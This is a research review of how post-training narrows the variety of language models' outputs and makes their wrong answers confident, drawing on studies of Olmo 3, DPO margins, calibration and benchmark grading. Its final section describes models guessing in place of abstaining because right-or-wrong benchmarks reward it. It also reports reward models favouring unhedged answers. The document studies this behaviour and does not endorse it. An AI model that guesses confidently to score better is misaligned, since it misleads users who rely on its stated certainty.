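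- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO, and has six versions for different kinds of reward.

The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety at SFT, so there was little left to lose at DPO. The Instruct line had more variety left after SFT and lost much of it at DPO. The same method can therefore have very different effects depending on the examples and the starting model. Both lines ended with similar levels of variety, so the data had more effect on when variety was lost than on how much was lost.

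Instruct was 38% less diverse than the base model after SFT, but its own round of SFT increased diversity. It started from the Think model after SFT, which had kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT raised the share to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources was responsible. That is plausible, but the new examples also covered different tasks and contained no reasoning. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune separate copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or ten teachers.

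RL-Zero's 93% does not prove that reinforcement learning is harmless either, since these models also improved much less. A language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's over 97% of the time. In Instruct, RLVR also lowered diversity on GSM8K by 37 points, after DPO had raised it by 21.

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this might have been why its answers were so similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues stopped it from reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points while embedding diversity barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. They concluded that removing the reasoning did not recover diversity on any task, and that the collapse is in the model's weights.

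Their own detailed results contradict the first of these conclusions for summaries. The win rates below are the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary:

| Summarisation task | Diversity: base | Diversity: Think | Diversity: Think without reasoning | Win rate: Think | Win rate: Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
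| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, over four-fifths of the lost diversity returned. The summaries also got worse, so some of the recovered diversity may have come from bad summaries.

Karouzos and colleagues split the drop in diversity into the part due to removing errors and the part that persisted among correct answers. The second part made up 57–64% of the drop on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, between the extremes of IFEval and HumanEval. These shares are uncertain because the averages the team reports for the final Think model imply about 70% for GSM8K and 65% for MBPP, though the tasks stay in the same order.

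Losing correct answers makes majority voting less useful, because a vote helps only if the samples differ. One RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the majority of 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

These results all come from one family of models at one size. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0, which reduced its diversity by about 11% and made the later losses look slightly smaller. Earlier work also found that the effect of post-training depends on the task. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues report that the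 same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

### When fine-tuning restores variety

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it fits the model to its examples under forward KL. If the examples are narrow, a model that fits them well will be narrow too, and if they are varied it should be varied. Skobelev and colleagues made this precise. Let $C$ be the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match, $p$ the distribution of the examples and $q$ the model. With KL in nats,

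$$|C(q) - C(p)| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

In the seasons example, people's answers match with probability 0.25 and the model's with 0.52, a gap of 0.27. The KL divergence is 0.43 nats, so the gap can be at most 0.66. If fine-tuning reduced the divergence to 0.01 nats, the gap could be at most 0.1.

A model that has seen too few examples can give answers that are too uniform or too varied. Random errors make its answers match each other more often. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and one round of fine-tuning gives a 60–40 split while another, on a different sample, gives 40–60. The two models average to the correct split, but two answers from the same model match with probability 0.52, compared with 0.50 for answers from two people. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. A model that initially spreads its probability more evenly than people's answers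 are spread will be too varied until it has seen enough data.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started out too narrow: their answers typically matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With enough examples, all four models' answers matched about as often as people's on every survey. On programming problems, some models had been too varied and others too narrow, and fine-tuning on human solutions brought both groups closer to the human level of variety.

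These results are good evidence that SFT does not inherently cause mode collapse. But the data were favourable because many different people had answered each survey question or solved each programming problem. Chatbot training datasets usually have one answer per prompt, often in the style of a few teachers, so the same loss fits the model to that style.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

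Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training narrows outputs for a different reason, which is that raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. If two jokes are equally funny, raters may therefore choose the more conventional one.

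Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. They write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $\alpha$ the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ noise. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

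When two answers are equally good, the bias increases the share of the one that was more common in the reference model. Without the bias, their proportions would stay the same. Suppose the reference model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 and the first joke's share rises to 94%.

To look for the bias in real ratings, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in a pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher log-probability more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

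This is convincing evidence of a correlation, but it does not show that raters are biased. When two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, and raters may prefer it for that reason.

The size of the effect is also in doubt, though its direction is much better supported. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the bias applies to the average log-probability per token, then for answers of 100 tokens the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the 60–40 split becomes only 61–39.

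Zhang and colleagues present the bias as more fundamental than any fault in the algorithm, since it would narrow outputs even if the reward model predicted raters' preferences perfectly. But the exponent depends on $\alpha/\beta$, so the narrowing depends on the objective as well as the bias. A bias of $\alpha = 0.57$ gives an exponent of 1.57 at $\beta = 1$ and 58 at $\beta = 0.01$.

The account also cannot explain every collapse. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety before any preference training. Typicality bias might enter SFT by another route, if raters choose the examples, as they did for text-davinci-002. Even there it fits badly. Raising probabilities to a power makes the favourite more dominant but never changes which answer is the favourite, and janus found that the fine-tuned model's preferences among numbers were mostly unrelated to davinci's. Sharpening davinci's distribution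 would have produced 42, not 97. (This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model.)

### Asking for several answers at once

If preference training favours the most typical reply, a user can get more variety by making a request whose typical reply is itself varied. In Zhang and colleagues' version, called verbalised sampling, the prompt asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each. Even a model that always gave its most likely reply would have to include five jokes. The user can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lowering the threshold made the answers more diverse.

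In creative writing, verbalised sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, and it recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones. When asked to name a US state, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalised sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12).

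Zhang and colleagues credit the request for probabilities, and found that it did better than asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no advantage on simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of the possible answers that each model covered when it could give up to 50:

| Model and format | Plain list | List with probabilities |
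|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's prompt | 89% | 90% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68% | 69% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. For both models, the choice between the two formats mattered more than asking for probabilities. The findings may differ because listing every valid answer to a simple question is a different task from writing varied stories.

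Most of the benefit on such questions probably comes from putting the answers in one reply, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. Separate samples lack that context. The list may therefore be varied even though the distribution for a single answer is as narrow as before.

### What a new prompt can recover

The success of these prompts only partly conflicts with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse is in the weights and that developers cannot fix it at the time of use. A model's weights determine a separate distribution for every prompt, so training can make the distribution for "tell me a joke" very narrow while leaving the one for "tell me five different jokes" fairly wide.

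Karouzos and colleagues tested whether turning off a model's reasoning at the time of use would restore variety, and it mostly did not. Outside summarisation, their results strongly support the conclusion that users cannot restore variety this way. However, they tested no other change at the time of use, so the results do not show that every such change would fail.

The format of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. Programs that run chatbots wrap each message in a chat template, which is fixed text marking where the user's and the model's turns begin. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that these templates reduce diversity, probably because nearly all post-training examples use the template and the model learns to associate it with the narrower style. This fits Janus's observation that prompts in the form of questions or instructions were the most likely to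 cause collapse. Comparing a base model on plain text with a chatbot in its template can therefore mix the effects of training and format.

Prompts can restore variety only if the model can still follow them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested how training affects this ability. The paper distinguishes default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses other views unless asked, from a loss of steerability, in which it fails to express them even when asked. For example, a chatbot that suggests a meat dish by default can still help a vegan if it changes its suggestion when the user mentions being vegan.

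They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They then tested three things on questions the model had not seen:

- which action it chose when the prompt mentioned no values
- whether it chose the right action when told to follow one side, and again when told to follow the other
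- whether it could identify which action expressed which side

With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, while their ability to follow instructions to take the other side declined more gradually. Both effects also appeared with DPO and RLHF, grew stronger when the KL penalty was weaker, and extended to topics left out of the training. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing the matching action from a list.

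When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed to identify which action matched the requested view. Only a small share of failures looked like refusals by a model that could identify the matching action. A user could not have restored the lost steerability with a better prompt, but further fine-tuning on identification questions alone restored much of it and left the default behavior mostly unchanged.

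Dierking and colleagues trained only on one-sided examples, and they caution that real chatbots learn from many objectives at once. Their experiment shows that enough one-sided training can reduce steerability, but it doesn't measure how much steerability current chatbots have lost. To remedy default collapse, they propose letting the developer choose how often each view should appear and then maximising reward within that limit. In their tests, this raised the reward on one pair of values and moved the balance of views on another pair closer to the chosen target.

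### Similarity across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that post-trained models of many families and sizes produce highly similar outputs. Asking several models therefore recovers less variety than one might hope. It would recover more if the models were narrow in different ways, for example if each always told a different joke.

Typicality bias could produce this similarity. Developers train base models on overlapping text, so the models' distributions may already be similar, and raters with similar tastes would push them in the same direction. Suppose two base models each tell the first joke 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Their jokes match 52% of the time. If preference training raises the first joke's share to 94% in both models, their jokes match 89% of the time.

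Models may also resemble each other because they were trained on answers from the same teacher models. The training examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model fine-tuned on another company's outputs can pick up the habits of the model that produced them, along with its skills. Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to the similarity, which would require models that share teachers but not raters, or raters but not teachers.

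People who write with these models also produce work that is more alike. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from a language model improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. They also cite Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), who found that people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people using another creativity tool, but that ideas differed less from user to user.

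## How post-training makes wrong answers confident

Post-training can make a model repeat one mistake in the same way it can make it repeat one joke. The formulas for preference training raise odds or probabilities to a power, which makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right.

### Sharpening a wrong answer

Suppose a base model answers a factual question wrongly with probability 0.4, gives the right answer with probability 0.3, and gives three other wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. Post-training then raises each probability to the eighth power and rescales the results to sum to one. (A typicality bias of 0.57 would produce about this exponent at $\beta = 0.08$.)

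| Answer | Base model | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 40% | 90.9% |
| Right answer | 30% | 9.1% |
| Each other wrong answer | 10% | 0.001% |

The effective number of choices falls from 4.1 to 1.4, which here produces a confident error. A similar fall would be mode collapse if the request had many good answers.

If the right answer had started as the most probable, the same operation would have raised its probability to 91%, so sharpening can improve accuracy overall. Suppose the base model gives these probabilities on 100 questions and is calibrated, so its most probable answer is right on 40 of them, its second on 30 and each of the others on 10. A single random sample is right 28% of the time before sharpening and 39% after. But the most probable answer is still wrong on 60 questions, and the model now gives it a probability of 91% instead of 40%. A developer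 who measured only accuracy would see the improvement but miss the overconfidence.

Slocum and colleagues predicted poor calibration from their formula for preference training, because the optimal distribution under that formula puts nearly all its probability on the preferred answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Soft Preference Learning, their method for lowering the exponent, reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice tests and made text more varied. Since one change to the objective reduced both problems, this is good evidence that overconfidence and lack of variety can share a cause.

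Greater certainty and less varied explanations do not always occur together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice tests, sampling five explanations for each chosen answer. Instruction tuning made every model more certain of its answers on every test, and the five explanations became more alike in wording. But certainty rose and variety fell together on only 55% to 78% of the questions in one test, depending on the model. Variety often rose by a second measure, the share of distinct word pairs. Both measures compare words rather than meanings, so the link could be closer than these results suggest.

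### Calibration before and after post-training

GPT-4 became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's technical report (2023). Its expected calibration error on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison with six pairs of newer open-weight models. They tested the post-trained versions with and without a chat template, to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives the calibration error on MMLU:

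| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template, while calibration worsened. Within each family, the larger model lost less calibration, so the loss might also be smaller in the largest commercial models. Outsiders usually cannot check this because the test requires the base model and its probabilities.

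Studies disagree about how post-training affects the confidence that models state in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training also worsened the calibration of stated confidence. Proskurina and colleagues found that calibration improved in six of nine cases, although stated confidence rose in all nine. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 82% of a set of school science questions correctly both before and after instruction tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. It went from being underconfident by 33 points to overconfident by 8.

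Proskurina and colleagues asked each model only about the answer it had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model that expresses high confidence in whatever answer it sees can do well on the first test but will do badly on the second.

Post-trained models can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when these models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, their semantic confidence was too low. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

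### Errors at near-certainty

An average calibration error can hide confident wrong answers, the mistakes that matter most to someone who relies on a model's confidence. In the preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so a three-token answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.86.

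| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong, base | Same share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Near-certain errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Near-certain correct answers also became more common, so the last two columns are a better measure of how far a user can trust a near-certain answer. For Qwen3 8B, near-certain errors rose 35-fold, but the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose about tenfold.

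Asking the same question again often fails to expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the near-certain errors came back unchanged. In a more detailed test of Mistral 7B, the right answer appeared in only 7% of the new samples.

This weakens semantic entropy, a popular way of detecting errors. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. High entropy suggests that the answer is unreliable. In the sharpening example, semantic entropy falls from 2.05 bits to 0.44, so the wrong answer no longer looks doubtful.

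Researchers rate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones.

The second figure probably has little bearing on ordinary questions. A similar detector, based on agreement between samples, scored 0.52 to 0.54 when the team tested it only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Samples usually agree on such answers whether they are right or wrong. On the same answers, the entropy of the network's final next-token distribution scored 0.69 to 0.73, so post-training had not removed every sign of uncertainty.

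The preprint's figures are inconsistent in several places:

- The increase for Qwen3 8B is 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold in the test of chat templates.
- Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after post-training in the main results, but rises in the breakdown by dataset.
- The introduction puts the increase without a chat template at 4.1 to 6.0 times the base model's errors, while the detailed results include a 13.7-fold increase for Mistral 7B.

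Near-certain errors become more common in every version, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to the weights rather than the template, but their counts do not support this for two of the three models in that test. Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors as a base model and 637 after post-training, but the post-trained model made only 108 without the template. For Qwen3 8B, the counts were 92, 924 and 378. The comparison is also uneven, because the base models' prompts included two solved examples and the prompts for the post-trained models without a template included none. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the format matters less when the answer is a single letter.

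### Which training stage adds the confidence

Huang and colleagues also tested each stage of Tülu 3 8B, an open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its answers stayed about three tokens long, so changes in length cannot explain the trend. The entropy in the table is for the first token of the answer.

| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
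| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 3.6 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 2.8 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 2.2 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 1.9 |

Every stage of post-training increased the number of near-certain answers, both right and wrong, but the wrong ones increased faster. They made up 4% of all near-certain answers in the base model, 8% after SFT, 12% after DPO and 13% after RLVR.

Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT alone was better calibrated than one also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is consistent with their theory, because SFT keeps the pretraining loss, which penalises miscalibration on text like the training examples, whereas DPO replaces that loss. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods compared, and that calibration improved after further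 fine-tuning designed for it.

A measure based on token probabilities can be misleading for models that write longer answers. In a second family that Huang and colleagues tested, near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had begun to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words with many alternatives lowered its average token probability. With the threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model made a slightly higher number of confident errors than the base model.

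### Where confidence forms in the network

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, then scores possible next tokens from the last layer's output. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies that scoring step to earlier layers, to track the gap between the two highest token scores at each layer. The gap stayed near zero for about the first 85% of the layers, then rose above 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up.

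This does not show that post-training created a new source of overconfidence. The analysis covered only answers that ended up near-certain, and the gap rose the same way for right and wrong answers and for base and post-trained models. Post-training made such answers far more common, but they formed at roughly the same depth in the network as before. A small gap in an early layer may also mean only that the layer stores information in a form the final step cannot decode.

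When Mistral 7B was nearly certain of a wrong answer to a general trivia question, the first token of the right answer typically ranked sixth, compared with 42nd on questions about more obscure subjects. The sharpening example, in which the right answer starts close behind the wrong one, therefore fits familiar facts better than obscure ones. For many obscure facts, the right answer was not a strong candidate to begin with, and post-training made the model more certain of a guess.

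### Preference training without a stopping point

DPO contains a possible cause of growing confidence in its loss function. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The margin $\Delta$ measures how much further apart training has moved the two answers than they were in the reference model. The loss always falls as $\Delta$ rises. The strength of the push is $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is 27% of $\beta$ when $\beta\Delta = 1$ and 0.7% of $\beta$ when $\beta\Delta = 5$, but never zero.

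In the formula, an 80–20 split among raters leads to extreme but finite odds of a million to one. But if each pair of answers appears only once in a dataset, the observed split is 100–0, and no finite margin is large enough to match it.

Huang and colleagues argue that DPO must therefore drive a model towards certainty about facts that the reference model did not know, but their proof has a gap. A growing margin means that the preferred answer is becoming more likely *relative to the rejected one*, which can happen without either becoming likely. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.1, training can lower the rejected answer to 0.001 and spread the difference over other answers, leaving the preferred answer at 0.3. The proof also does not show that large margins on training pairs carry over to new questions, which only an experiment can settle.

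In their experiment, they capped $\beta\Delta$ at

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\Big(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\Big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the cap, it stops affecting training. With $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain, and would be 1.4 if it spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

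They trained a version of Mistral 7B that had already gone through post-training, using 3,000 preference pairs. It began with 1,615 near-certain errors:

| Passes through the data | Errors, ordinary DPO | Errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
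| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The cap on margins reduced errors by 35.3% after eight passes but only 2.4% after one. This is good evidence that unlimited margins cause harm in prolonged training, which Huang and colleagues call a stress test. Unlimited margins do not explain most of this model's near-certain errors, which were present before the experiment began. Ordinary DPO had added only 15 such errors after one pass. Calibration remained poor with the cap, with an error of 0.363 after ten passes, compared with 0.410 without it. On Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO did not produce runaway margins, and the cap made little difference.

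A weaker KL penalty also led to more near-certain errors, as the sharpening formula predicts. After one pass of ordinary DPO, there were 1,595 such errors at $\beta = 0.2$ and 1,701 at $\beta = 0.05$.

### Rewards for sounding certain

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models used in RLHF often gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, whether or not the answers were correct. Training a chatbot with these reward models taught it to express more confidence.

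Even a small bonus for unhedged answers has a large effect under the usual KL-penalised objective. Suppose a model hedges half of its answers to hard questions, and the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of an unhedged answer. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy makes the unhedged version $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely as the hedged one, so the model hedges less than 2% of the time. The bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, so the wording no longer helps a user tell them apart.

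Unlike sharpening, this can change how a model presents an answer without changing which answers it assigns high probability. Developers can counter the bias by making training rewards depend on whether the model's stated confidence was justified.

A small test found no clear evidence that rewarding a model for agreeing with the user has a similar effect. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B for two passes through the data to give agreeable answers. Calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.38$), so the result does not support the title. A simple adjustment to the models' scores after training reduced calibration error by 40% to 64%, as one would expect if part of the error came from sharpening the models' probabilities in a similar way on every question.

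### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

SFT can encourage false statements even when all its examples are true. If an example gives the year an obscure church was built and the model learned nothing about that fact in pretraining, it can only memorise the answer. It may also learn a general habit of giving a specific year even when its training did not supply one.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sampled a model's answers to many factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets with different proportions of unknown facts. The models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As they learned them, they made more mistakes on questions they could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping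 training early avoided most of these extra mistakes.

This is strong evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the mix of facts. However, they measured accuracy, not confidence, so the study explains how fine-tuning can add errors but not why a model would assign those errors a probability of 0.95. The result may matter most when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, which are likely to contain many facts the small model has not learned.

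### Signals of knowledge inside the model

A model can answer as if it can recall a fact even when it contains information indicating that it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for such information in Google's Gemma 2 models. These networks break down a model's internal activity into features that researchers can often interpret. Some features were active for people, films and places that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for names it did not recognise.

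When the team artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat model declined to answer questions about famous subjects. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about subjects it had never encountered. The team had found these features using the base model, so post-training apparently taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to decline.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered when asked about Michael Jordan but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because nothing suppressed the default features.

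The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one he did not write. Recognising his name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal. The team's tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that such failures happen but not how often.

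Consistent with this account, Huang and colleagues found that near-certain errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, rather than for the most famous ones. A model may have seen such names often enough to recognise them without learning much about them.

Other methods also suggest that post-training leaves much of the internal signal intact. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell near-certain right answers from near-certain wrong ones. At layer 24 of 32 in Mistral 7B, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 before DPO and 0.79 after ten passes. This undercuts the preprint's claim that the network's internal activity gives no early warning of confident errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that, in all three model families tested, the internal directions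 that govern stated confidence in the base models could also raise or lower it in the post-trained versions.

Prompts can bring out some of this information, though not reliably. When Huang and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, 75% of its near-certain errors disappeared, but so did 35% of its near-certain correct answers. When they asked the DPO version of Tülu 3 to review its own answers, it withdrew almost all of them, right or wrong.

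A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, placed either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence estimate. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining, so a user can get a more accurate estimate by presenting the model's answer as their own and asking how likely it is to be right.

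## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can give an answer even when its internal activity indicates that it doesn't know one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way people grade models encourages this, much as an exam that gives nothing for a blank encourages students to guess. Their argument has four steps:

- Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
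- Under this scoring, the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.
- Developers optimise their models for these benchmarks.
- Models therefore keep guessing, even after post-training that aims to reduce false statements.

### The incentive to guess

The second step holds whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being right. At least one plausible answer must be right, so the probabilities of the plausible answers add up to at least 1. If the number of answers is finite, at least one has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score equal to its probability, while abstaining scores 0. For a birthday the model has never seen, a random date earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

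The incentive to guess is weaker when a guess is unlikely to be right. A hundred blind guesses at birthdays would earn about 0.27 points on average, compared with 25 on a multiple-choice test with four options. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards guessing more on questions that a model partly knows than on completely unfamiliar facts.

Suppose two models correctly answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 40 right. The guessing model scores 64% and the abstaining model 60%, so the guessing model ranks higher despite making 360 errors.

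To check the first step, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent sources: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for abstaining. In SWE-bench, a programming test, a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty both score 0. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

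Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM's full collection includes tests that accept "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the rest. They contrast abstention with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies. One test is enough to discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on other tests, whereas abstaining loses points on almost all of them. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises their expected score whenever the search fails.

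### Penalties and confidence thresholds

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. The table gives the expected score for a model that is 30% sure of its answer and for one that is 80% sure:

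| Threshold | Penalty | 30% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

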